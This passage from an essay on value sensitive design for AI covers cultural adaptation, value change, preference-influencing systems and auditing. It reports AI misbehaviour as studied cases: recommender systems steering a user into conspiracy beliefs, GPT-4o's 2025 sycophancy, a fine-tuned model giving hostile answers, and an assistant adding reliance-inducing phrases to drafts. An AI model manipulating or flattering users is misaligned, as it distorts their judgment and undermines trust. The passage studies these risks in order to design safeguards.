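A system that adapts to a person's presumed culture may stereotype her. For example, the assistant might infer from a pupil's surname that her family makes decisions together, and so address a reply about her health to her father. That inference might be right on average for families from the country her surname suggests but wrong for hers, since most variation in people's values lies within countries. In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models' imitations of 16 demographic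 groups with answers from 3,200 people. The models tended to portray a group as outsiders imagine it and to make its members too similar. It is safer to adapt to what people have said or done, such as by replying in Turkish to a message in Turkish, and to ask about the rest.

A model that adapts to individuals poses a different danger, because it may tell them what they like to hear. This can look like respect for their values, and users can't easily notice it because they don't see the answers other people get. In an example from OpenAI's new Spec, a user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give both sides' arguments unless he explicitly requests a partisan view. By the same principle, the assistant at the clinic could use a gentler tone with a patient who distrusts vaccines, but should not give her a lower estimate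 of how well they work.

It is harder to tell whether an adaptation is acceptable when it changes what a person learns first. If a patient is known to worry about a vaccine's side effects, it seems reasonable for the assistant to begin with them. But if it does so every time, she may think worse of the vaccine than someone who received the same facts in another order. The clinic could reduce this risk by having a nurse decide which facts every patient must see and where they appear.

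Adaptation also makes a system harder to predict. McKinlay and colleagues compare two kinds of system. One has its own clearly defined values and applies them differently in each setting, while the other's only value is to satisfy its stakeholders. They call the second flexible but unpredictable, and think the first would be safer and easier to audit. OpenAI similarly argues that specific rules make behaviour more consistent across similar requests and easier to understand.

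An assistant that behaves the same way in every setting can also surprise its users. A pupil who is used to her school's customs would not expect it to treat her message as a clinic would. She needs the assistant to behave consistently within the school, and she needs the school to tell her the rules. An auditor also needs separate tests for each new setting, because a good result at the clinic doesn't show that the assistant will be safe at the school.

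Finally, a setting's norms may be unjust. Suppose teachers at the school have always told parents when a pupil is in a relationship. A boy writes to a counsellor that he has a boyfriend and is afraid of how his father would react. If the assistant followed local custom, it would draft a letter telling his parents about the relationship.

Nissenbaum anticipated this problem. In her theory, a flow of information that departs from established norms is suspect at first. People can then ask whom the old and new practices would harm, which moral and political values are involved, and which practice better serves the purposes of the setting. If a school exists partly to look after its pupils, there is a strong reason against the custom, because pupils who expect the school to expose them will stop asking for help. A parent might reply that a school also exists to help families raise children as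 they see fit. Nissenbaum's questions show where the two sides disagree, but someone still has to decide between them.

A developer could decide for everyone by making the protection a hard rule. This would help the boy even if his school gave the opposite instruction, but it would also let one company settle a question that people in different societies answer differently. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the points they disagreed with. A survey of that size can inform general principles, but it can't represent the pupils of every school.

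The designer can make less depend on the answer by setting the assistant never to write to parents about a pupil's relationships and to refer such messages to the counsellor, who can find out whether the boy would be safe at home. The school's custom may still be unjust, but a person would have to carry it out and take responsibility for it.

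## Keeping an AI system in line with values that change

The clinic's designer based her requirements on a few weeks of interviews and trials, but the clinic may use the assistant for ten years. To keep the assistant acceptable for that long, she has to anticipate how people's values might change, build it so that the clinic can change it, monitor what people value, decide which changes to act on, and revise the assistant.

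A supplier can replace a language model overnight, while a power station takes years to rebuild. That speed makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also tempts companies to skip the earlier steps. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel worries that companies are developing generative AI too fast to think about values at all, let alone changing ones.

### Anticipating change

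Van der Weij and colleagues recommend writing techno-moral scenarios, which describe how a technology and people's moral views might change together. A team first describes people's current moral views. It then works out what controversies the technology might cause, and finally imagines how people might settle them.

At the clinic, patients now expect somebody to have read their messages. A controversy might begin when a patient learns that a receptionist barely read a draft before sending it to her. Some patients would be angry, while others would say they only care whether the answer is correct. The dispute might end with patients ranking privacy above speed and not wanting software to read their messages, or insisting that a person write every reply.

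Kudina and Verbeek considered such scenarios too speculative. The scenarios are poor predictions, but the designer can use them to find out which changes would cause her system the most trouble.

Some teams use software to build scenarios. De Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, applied a method called cross-impact balances to voice assistants and to gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. People judge whether each possible development would encourage or hinder the others, and a program then finds the combinations that fit together, though these may still be unlikely.

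In 2010 Batya Friedman and Lisa Nathan proposed multi-lifespan design for problems that people are unlikely to solve within one lifetime. Their main case was recovery from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The United Nations had set up a temporary tribunal to try those responsible, and much of what its staff had learned would be lost when it closed. In 2008 Friedman's team recorded video interviews with 49 of the staff, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and interpreters.

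The team wanted people to be able to use and trust the recordings generations later. It published a digital fingerprint of the files, a number that changes if anyone alters them. File formats and fingerprinting methods go out of date, so someone will have to keep renewing both. The team also asked Rwandans how they might use the material and left later generations free to interpret it.

Nobody yet knows whether the project has succeeded on its own timescale. Preserving a record for so long also has a drawback, because a witness who agreed to appear in 2008, or her grandchildren, may later wish that she hadn't. The lesson for a system with a shorter life is to preserve the reasons for decisions. If the clinic records why staff must have a message open for 20 seconds, a future manager can tell whether the reason still holds.

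### Building in room for change

Van de Poel proposed three features that help a technology cope with value change:

- Adaptability means that people can change the system itself. The clinic could keep its rules about wording in a file that staff can edit. The cost is extra testing, since ten settings that are either on or off produce 1,024 combinations. Adaptability also makes it as easy to remove a protection as to add one.
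- Flexibility in use means that people can use the same system in different ways. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that people can adjust by hand. At the clinic, nurses can discard a draft and telephone instead. This takes staff time, and the care a patient receives may depend on who is on duty.
- Value robustness means that a design stays good enough if people rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. The cost is usually that the design serves today's values less well than one made only for them.

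These features can conflict. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that engineers sometimes make a device technically robust, so that it keeps working in unusual conditions, by giving users fewer ways to change it.

The wording of a requirement can also leave more or less room for change. Refrigerator designers once specified safety as the absence of a flammable coolant, so they chose CFCs. After scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer and governments banned CFCs, designers respecified safety as a low risk of explosion. Refrigerators by then needed much less coolant, so a flammable one could meet the new requirement. If designers had specified a low risk of explosion from the start, they could have reconsidered flammable coolants as soon as refrigerators needed less coolant.

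### Choosing between two designs

To design for value robustness, Van der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values and choosing the design with the best average score across them. Suppose the clinic's designer is comparing two versions of the assistant. Design A reads every message and keeps a history of each patient, so its drafts are fast and personal. Design B keeps no history and lets patients opt out, which leaves staff with more writing to do. She scores each from 0 to 10 under today's values and under the two outcomes in her scenario:

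| | Today's values | Privacy matters more than speed | A person should write every reply | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5.33 |
| Design B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.67 |

B has the better plain average. But a plain average gives each set of values the same weight, as if today's values had only a one-in-three chance of lasting. Let *p* be the chance that they last, and suppose that the two later sets are equally likely. A then averages 3.5 if values change and B averages 6.5, so their expected scores are:

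- Design A: 9*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 5.5*p*
- Design B: 7*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*) = 6.5 + 0.5*p*

A is better only when 5*p* is greater than 3, which means that today's values must have more than a 60% chance of lasting.

This calculation treats the future as a single moment. If the designer is sure today's values will last for the first half of the system's life, those years count in A's favour whatever happens later. A is then better if today's values have more than a 20% chance of lasting through the second half. Adaptability matters too. If the clinic could replace A with B as soon as values changed, and today's values had a 50% chance of lasting, A would be the better choice as long as replacing it reduced the score by less than 2 points.

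A design can have a good average score and still do badly under one set of values. A third design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would average 7 and beat both A and B, but it would be nearly useless if patients came to want a person to write every reply. Van der Weij and colleagues want a robust design to be "good enough" under each set of values, so the designer should set a minimum score before comparing averages.

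To estimate the probability that patients will still hold today's values in ten years, the designer could start with the clinic's own history. If the clinic wrote 20 rules about patients' messages ten years ago and has since had to change seven because people's expectations changed, 65% of the rules lasted. With only 20 rules, though, the rate for similar rules could easily be below 60%. Surveys show how fast general values have changed, but views about a particular practice often change faster. She could also ask several people who know the field for estimates, preferably ones whose earlier forecasts she can check.

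She doesn't need an exact figure, only a reason to think the chance is above or below 60%. The scores are guesses as well. If she gave A a 5 under both later sets of values, the threshold would fall to about 43%. When small changes like this alter the answer, it makes sense to compare the worst outcomes. These are 3 for A and 6 for B, so she chooses B.

### Monitoring what people value

ValueMonitor, a program developed at Delft, looks for value change in large collections of text. Its method comes from *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* by de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021), who wanted to avoid simple keyword searches because people often discuss a value without naming it. For example, an article about encryption may concern privacy without using the word. A search for "private" may also return articles about ownership.

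The method relies on a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Researchers steer it towards a value by supplying a few "anchor" words. De Wildt and colleagues used "renewable energy" as an anchor for sustainability in a collection of 21,731 articles on nuclear energy. The model missed 293 articles that used words such as "sustainable", including some about the careful use of resources. The team got better results with near-synonyms such as "renewable" and "durable".

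Once the model has its topics, researchers count how many documents concern each value in each year. De Wildt and colleagues found that sustainability appeared as a topic in writing on energy policy in the 1970s, although they had expected it to emerge in the 1980s. Authors began to use the word "sustainability" only in the late 1980s. In articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the most common value until the late 1980s, when safety overtook it. The researchers also expected authors to treat privacy increasingly as a matter of information. Articles about the privacy of communications did become more common, but the eight meanings of privacy that the researchers tracked seemed to coexist.

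De Wildt and colleagues warn that such counts are hard to interpret. Authors may write more about safety because they care more about it or because engineers have found new ways to improve it. The choice of texts and anchor words can also bias the results.

The method also needs more validation. The researchers measured how well the topics fitted the texts and searched for articles that the model had missed, but their main article reports no comparison with human readers. They cite as a success an article on smart electricity meters, which the model linked to privacy although the abstract never mentions the word. They reason that combining data from many homes is a known way to protect privacy. But the abstract describes how to recover every household's meter reading and suggests using the data to influence what consumers do, so a reader could easily conclude that the model was wrong. The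 problem extends beyond this project. *Beyond standardization*, a review of how social scientists validate topic models, reports concern about the lack of clear standards.

In Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum's *How to better understand value change?* (2023), de Wildt says that the pilot version of ValueMonitor covers only Dutch news over a fairly short period. He has also noticed that scientific papers discuss privacy more positively than newspapers do, and he wonders whether Twitter mostly shows people's values clashing. The description of the *ValueMonitor software* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2023) calls it a way to analyse how moral values have changed. The 2021 article said more cautiously that the method is better at tracing what people in a society value than what they have good moral reason to value.

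ValueMonitor could therefore alert the clinic to a public debate about AI in medicine, but it couldn't show that the clinic's patients had changed their minds. If the designer had permission to run a similar program on patients' messages, she would first have to check it against human readers. Suppose it links 50 of 200 messages to confidentiality, and readers agree about 35 of those but find 15 others that it missed. The program is right about 70% of the messages it picks out, and it finds 70% of the messages about confidentiality. She would have to repeat the check every year, because patients may start to express the same concern in new words.

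The clinic's designer can survey patients directly. Surveying the same people each time gives the clearest evidence of change. *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?* compared answers that people in the Netherlands gave during the pandemic with the same people's answers to a 2017 survey. A survey that recruits new people each year can show a difference even if nobody has changed their mind. The designer also asks patients what they mean by a word such as "private", in case its meaning has changed but their ratings haven't.

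Complaints often arrive sooner than survey results and describe real events. But the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain, and patients who have given up on the clinic may not complain at all. Ratings of individual replies are easier to collect, but they record whether someone liked a reply at the time, which may have little to do with whether it was true or good for them.

### Deciding whether to act

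A system that adjusted to every new piece of data would often mistake a compromise for a change of values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that learned from this episode might conclude that she no longer values honesty. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to consider people's values over long periods, during which people tend to return to their values after such compromises. They leave open how a system should tell a long compromise from a real change.

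The clinic's designer decides in advance what will start a review. One trigger is a change of at least ten percentage points in the answers to any question in the yearly survey. Another is a single complaint that the assistant has exposed a diagnosis, because more people could suffer the same harm while the clinic waited for a trend. Before deciding whether to change anything, the clinic has to establish whether values have changed or the assistant has started to behave differently, and then whether there are good grounds for the new values.

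*Value Change Sensitive Design*, a chapter that draws on process philosophy, recommends monitoring the other main elements of a project along with its values, from the first design through maintenance. At the clinic, these would include the people affected and the work the assistant does. If the clinic starts to treat children, for example, a requirement can become outdated even if nobody's values have changed.

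### Revising the model and its specification

The clinic can make many revisions without retraining the model, by changing the rules in its own software or rewriting the assistant's instructions. It can undo either change within minutes. Retraining may be necessary if the model keeps failing to follow the instructions, but its effects are harder to predict.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Mehar Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed the values much, partly because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. When the researchers made preference data with clearly contrasting values, the outcome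 depended on the training algorithm. A developer who trains a model on fresh preferences from the public might therefore see little change in its values, even if the public no longer agrees with them.

Retraining can also change far more than intended. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without telling the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The clinic is unlikely to train its assistant on insecure code, but the study is a good reason to repeat all the old tests after any retraining, including tests of behaviour that nobody meant to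 change.

If the clinic rents its model, the supplier may replace it without asking the clinic. The designer wants a contract that gives the clinic notice of each update and lets it keep using the old version while she tests the new one.

Developers also revise their behaviour specifications, and some have asked the public for help, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. The model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics.

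The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But people in one country voted only once, so their principles will become outdated like any others. To keep up with changing values, a developer would have to repeat the exercise and say which results it had rejected. If the participants already use the developer's models every day, the models may have influenced their votes.

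### When the system changes the values it tracks

So far, the assistant has responded to changes it did not cause. If it influences what patients want and then adapts to those wants, satisfying them is weak evidence that it serves patients well.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of this problem. AI developers usually represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which scores each action, and assume that the function stays the same. In the paper's model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can then change both the world and how the person will judge the next action.

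In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob does not want to see them. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose the system aims for the highest total reward and scores each action by what Bob thinks at the time:

| Step | Bob's state when the system acts | Reward for showing conspiracies | Running total |
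|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Conspiracy theorist | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Conspiracy theorist | +100 | +100 |

If the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This is true even if the system has no hostile purpose and measures what Bob wants correctly. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible states and a one-way change between them. If the change would eventually raise the person's average reward above any level possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

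Planning less far ahead does not always help. Clickbait gets an immediate click and only later reduces users' trust in the website, so a system optimised only for the next click will favour it. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid this.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts with no interest in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will steer him to remain one and draw him back if he begins to change his mind. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, because he may ask for more of the same.

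Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system, and find a serious weakness in each:

| What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The person's approval at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Approval by the person's original preferences | It can entrench mistakes |
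| Approval by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping the person develop better ones, and can still encourage harmful influence |
| Approval at each moment, as long as the person changes only as they would have without the system | It may allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Approval of the next action only | It can encourage clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
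| Approval by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| An outcome that the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, whatever their preferences became | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The last goal is the most cautious. In Bob's case it rules out showing him conspiracy theories, because his original self would object. But it would also rule out teaching mathematics to a pupil who hates it now and would later be glad to have learned it. The numbers in Bob's example would be the same if the system were offering him exercise classes that he dreaded at first and came to love, so no one can tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable.

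*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this work that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, and that developers also need a view on how to evaluate preference changes. The same objection applies to value robustness. If the clinic would build only designs that were acceptable under every possible set of values, it would probably build nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that somebody has to make a moral judgment about preference changes. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage without a complete theory when they help friends whose preferences change.

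The examples are small and assume that the designer knows exactly how a person's preferences will change. They prove that each goal can fail, but they can't show how often real systems fail this way.

### Following approval instead of values

Carroll and colleagues warned that training a language model on people's approval might teach it to flatter them. A clear case came a year later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

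In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

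Users' values had not changed in those few days. They wanted honest help before the update and complained when they didn't get it. OpenAI had used approval of single answers as evidence of what people valued, but approval stopped matching what they valued once a model learned to produce answers that won approval. The company later said it would treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numerical results looked good.

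The episode does not show that the model changed anyone's preferences, but experiments suggest that flattery can affect people's judgment. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two such experiments in 2025, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a developer that relied on their ratings would have chosen the flattering model. The experiments measured effects soon after a conversation, so they don't show how long the effects last.

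### The lock-in hypothesis

A model used by millions of people may affect the values of a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that people and language models could reinforce each other's beliefs until the alternatives nearly disappear. The model learns what users believe and repeats it to them. Users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and developers then train the next model on what these users say.

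Qiu and colleagues first analyse this loop mathematically. Each person repeatedly makes noisy measurements of some quantity and also hears the AI's estimate, which it has compiled from everyone's beliefs. People don't realise that the estimate already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Let *N* be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. The group will almost certainly settle on a false answer if:

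(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group goes wrong if both weights are just above 0.1, even though each side then discounts the other's opinion almost tenfold. This condition looks easy to meet in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust may fall as a group grows. The model also concerns a question with a correct answer. It can explain how people become too confident, but it does not identify which values would be a mistake.

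They then ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four controversial subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the whole group's opinions. In every run, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and copies of one language model may well agree more readily than people do.

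The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the website switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

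Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. Their data also record what people typed, not what they believed. Someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion simply because its answers were dull. The study gives developers a good reason to watch for lock-in, but it doesn't establish that lock-in is happening.

### Safeguards and who should authorise a change

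The most useful safeguard is evidence from people whom the system has not influenced. The clinic's designer therefore includes in her yearly survey patients who contact the clinic only by telephone, and arranges for a similar nearby clinic without an assistant to ask its patients the same questions. She also keeps patients' ratings out of the assistant's training so that it isn't rewarded for pleasing people. Staff still use the ratings to find bad replies.

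She also tests for influence directly. Every month, a nurse checks a sample of drafts for flattery and for phrases that encourage patients to rely on the assistant. A month after a reply, some patients receive a second question asking whether it helped. A delayed answer is less likely to reflect the reply's pleasant tone, but it can't reveal an influence that has lasted.

A year after the launch, the survey triggers a review. Before the launch, 40% of patients said the clinic could answer questions about symptoms without staff reading them. Now 62% say so. The managers want to drop the rule that staff must read these messages. Dropping it would save several hours a day.

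At the nearby clinic, the figure rose only from 41% to 44%. If the two clinics would otherwise have changed in the same way, the assistant accounts for about 19 of the 22 percentage points. The new opinion still has some value, because patients may have learned from experience that the replies are good. But staff had read all of those messages, or were supposed to, so patients had no experience of the arrangement they now said they would accept. The designer also finds that a recent update to the model had added the sentence "You can rely on this answer" to many drafts, and that staff had been leaving it in.

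The managers shouldn't decide this alone, since they would gain from the change. Patients' approval is not enough either, because the assistant helped to produce it. The assistant should have no part in authorising changes to its own limits. The designer proposes that staff may change the tone of replies themselves, but that any change to a protection must go to a panel of patients, nurses and a doctor responsible for safety. The panel sees the evidence and can refuse the change, and it must publish its reasons and set a date to review the question. It can't override the law or the health regulator, or change the model's specification, which the supplier decides.

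The panel keeps the rule about reading messages and has the sentence removed from the drafts. It also agrees to a three-month trial in which patients can choose automatic answers to questions about opening hours. Two members wanted the trial to include repeat prescriptions, but the others refused because patients sometimes mention a new symptom when they ask for one.

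## Judging whether the work was done and whether it helps

The clinic's panel makes decisions about the clinic's own assistant, but auditors, funders and buyers usually see only a finished system and a claim that its makers took people's values into account. Suppose a group of schools is considering buying the assistant used at the first school and hires an auditor to check this claim there. She can't repeat the designer's interviews, but she can ask for records and test some of them.

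### Five checks

| Question | What to ask for | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the team consult, and whom did it leave out? | The list of stakeholders, with a reason for each omission | Everyone consulted already used the system |
| Where does each requirement come from? | A record linking each requirement to a value and to the evidence for it | Every requirement has the same source, or none has any |
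| In which settings did the team test the system? | The test cases, results and dates, and permission to run new tests | All the tests took place at another organisation |
| What would lead the team to revise it? | Written triggers and a log of past reviews | "We monitor it continuously" |
| Who decides? | Minutes that name who approved the system and who could have refused | Only people who gain from the system |

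The auditor starts with the school's list of stakeholders. The designer interviewed nine teachers and 14 parents but no pupils, and recorded that the head teacher thought getting parents' permission would take too long. Recording the gap was honest, but the school fails this check because pupils write many of the messages and could suffer most from a careless reply.

Next, the auditor picks some requirements and traces each to its source. One rule is that parents receive a copy of a reply only if a teacher adds them, and the record links this rule to tests in which drafts revealed pupils' health problems. Another rule, copied from the clinic, requires staff to keep certain messages open for 20 seconds, but the 20 seconds came from timing nurses, and nobody has timed teachers.

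The assistant mishandled nine of the designer's 40 test messages. The school has since rewritten the assistant's instructions and reports no mistakes in a new set of 40. But an assistant that mishandles 7% of such messages would handle 40 in a row correctly about once in 18 tries, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 0.055. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence, the auditor would need about 300 messages with no mistakes. She writes her own messages, in case the school adjusted the assistant until it passed the ones the school already had.

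The school also copied the clinic's triggers for a review, but one of them depends on a yearly survey that the school doesn't run. The clinic's panel has no authority over the school, so the head teacher decides alone.

A team can write its records after the event to satisfy an auditor, so the auditor phones two of the interviewed parents to ask whether the notes match what they said. She also asks the designer to name something changed or dropped because of the interviews. If the designer can't, the interviews probably had little influence.

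### How many projects do all the work

Many published VSD projects would have trouble passing these checks. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviews VSD in general, and *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews its use for AI. Both count what researchers reported doing.

| | Winkler and Spiekermann | Cociancig and Heuer |
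|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any | AI |
| Years covered | 1996–2016 | 2000–2024 |
| Publications found | 229 | 474 |
| Projects or studies analysed | 17 | 37 |
| Carried out all three investigations | 17 (a condition of inclusion) | 21 |
| Reported repeating an investigation or phase | 4 | 1 |

Of the 219 publications that Winkler and Spiekermann could obtain, 106 applied none of VSD's three investigations. The other 113 consisted of 63 that only analysed the meaning of values, 22 that contributed to particular methods, 11 that proposed extensions to VSD, and 17 that developed a technology using all three investigations. A philosopher can write a useful paper on privacy without building anything, so the small number of complete projects is not a fault in itself.

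The gaps within the 17 complete projects matter more. Only three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders, and only seven reported participants' demographics. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one, the groupware study that introduced value dams and flows, used a structured method to deal with such conflicts. Winkler and Spiekermann could not clearly tell how any of the projects had arrived at its conceptualisations.

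They were alarmed that only four projects reported going back to an earlier investigation. Their table shows that all four had studied people before working on the technology. None of the seven projects that worked on the technology before studying people reported going back. Teams may be reluctant to reopen their decisions once they have built something, but with so few projects, chance alone would produce this split about 9% of the time.

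The review measures what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did, since some of the 17 publications are only a few pages long. A buyer has the same problem, because she can't give a team credit for work it didn't record.

Anne Gerdes and Tove Frandsen reviewed the technical side of VSD in 2023. Cociancig and Heuer cite this review and the 2018 one as evidence that researchers often neglect technical investigations.

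In Cociancig and Heuer's own sample, 34 of the 37 studies included conceptual work and 21 (57%) carried out all three investigations. The samples are too different to compare this share with the 17 out of 113, because Cociancig and Heuer excluded papers that applied no investigation and papers that built parts of VSD into a method of their own.

Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating a phase. Some refined prototypes after testing them, so the figure depends on what counts as repetition, but it is still low for a technology that can change after release.

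Cociancig and Heuer also found that researchers described their technical work vaguely, with phrases such as "technical analyses". Most technical investigations translated values into design requirements, but few used a structured method such as the value hierarchy. Engin Bozdag and van de Poel admitted in one of the studies that "usually more than one translation is possible". If so, a team needs to record why it chose its translation.

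Part of the difficulty is specific to AI. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), a summary of the review by the German internet research centre CAIS, notes that an AI system may be a single model or a large arrangement of people and machines. A team that defines its system as the model alone will probably list fewer stakeholders.

According to Malak Sadek and colleagues, cited by Cociancig and Heuer, VSD projects often start from a prepared list of values, while those dealing with AI combine lists with what stakeholders say. Microsoft's HAX workbook and the consulting firm PwC's responsible AI process use values chosen in advance, and neither explicitly tells a team to identify its stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel's version of VSD, by contrast, adds stakeholders' own values to published ones.

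### Designers who use AI to design AI

Designers now use generative AI to think up AI products, so the tool's assumptions may end up in the product. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 18 designers who had all used AI in their work. Each chose one value and had 20 minutes to work with generative AI to design an AI product that designers might use three years from now. The researchers also interviewed them.

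The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing how a product would fulfil their chosen value. They also considered whether the tool's assumptions might carry over into their designs and affect future users. For instance, if a tool often suggests ways to save time, a designer may start to treat speed as the product's purpose without having decided that it should be.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues say that the exercise was not a formal VSD process. The designers worked with one value each, so they did not have to map conflicts between several. The product was for people like themselves, and they consulted nobody else it might affect. No group worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the tool made designers more or less alert to harm. The study does suggest that an auditor should look for requirements for what a system should achieve, because a team may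 have concentrated on what the system should avoid.

### Whether the method produces better systems

Good designers who have never heard of VSD also interview users, test prototypes and fix what goes wrong. To show that VSD helps, an evaluation would have to show that it adds something to these practices.

*Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) treats the evaluation of VSD as an unsolved problem. In the part on evaluation, Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas explain that early projects, such as one on cookies, were meant only to show that the method was possible.

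Friedman and Vermaas suggest four ways to evaluate VSD as a whole, which would provide evidence of very different strength:

- Researchers could show that it produces designs that support moral values in many fields. This would show that it is widely usable, but other methods might do as well.
- They could show that stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of standard design. This is the most useful comparison, although people can accept a system that harms others.
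- They could apply VSD successfully where standard design has failed. But the second team would have the advantage of knowing what went wrong the first time.
- They could convince particular audiences that it works. This might help the method spread, but people can be convinced of something false.

None of the studies described above makes the second comparison. Winkler and Spiekermann report no project in which one team used VSD and another worked on the same problem without it. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues write that work in VSD "demonstrates" that considering values from the start leads to qualitatively different outcomes, but outcomes can differ without being better.

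A fair trial might give 20 teams the same brief, time and budget, and choose ten at random to use VSD. People affected by the systems would then judge them without knowing which method each team had used. Without equal time and budgets, VSD teams might do better only because they spent longer on interviews. The researchers would also have to decide in advance whose judgment counts, since a clinic's managers and its patients might prefer different systems. Such a trial would be expensive, which may be one reason researchers rely on case studies.

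Winkler and Spiekermann also report no long-term follow-up of a released system, and they call for more best practices whose long-term effects researchers have evaluated. A follow-up would need to compare the system with one designed without VSD. For example, one of the 17 complete projects studied bus drivers' attitudes to tools that tell passengers when a bus will arrive. Passengers might like such a tool simply because it tells them when their bus is coming, which an app designed without VSD could also do.

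Friedman and colleagues want a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones. Without it, nobody can estimate how often value sensitive design fails. Even a known failure can be hard to interpret, because the cause may be the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed project. A defender who always blamed the designer would make the method impossible to refute, so it would help to agree beforehand on what counts as applying it properly.

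Evidence from industry is also thin. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* examined whether practitioners' design methods include VSD and found only limited application, with some recent progress. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers to explore how VSD could improve the toolkits that developers use. The workshops can help toolkit designers, but they can't show whether products made with the toolkits treat people better. Companies may use VSD without publishing the results, so the lack of reports doesn't show that VSD fails.

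### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

Buyers may find a standard easier to ask for than a research method. The best known in this field is IEEE 7000-2021, which the engineering association IEEE developed over five years. The international standards bodies adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard builds on earlier work by Sarah Spiekermann, who also co-wrote the 2018 review. Value-based engineering condenses it into fewer steps for practical use.

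An organisation that follows the standard works through four main activities:

- It describes how the system will operate, in what surroundings, and whom it may affect.
- It asks stakeholders about values, ranks them, and records the most important in a value register.
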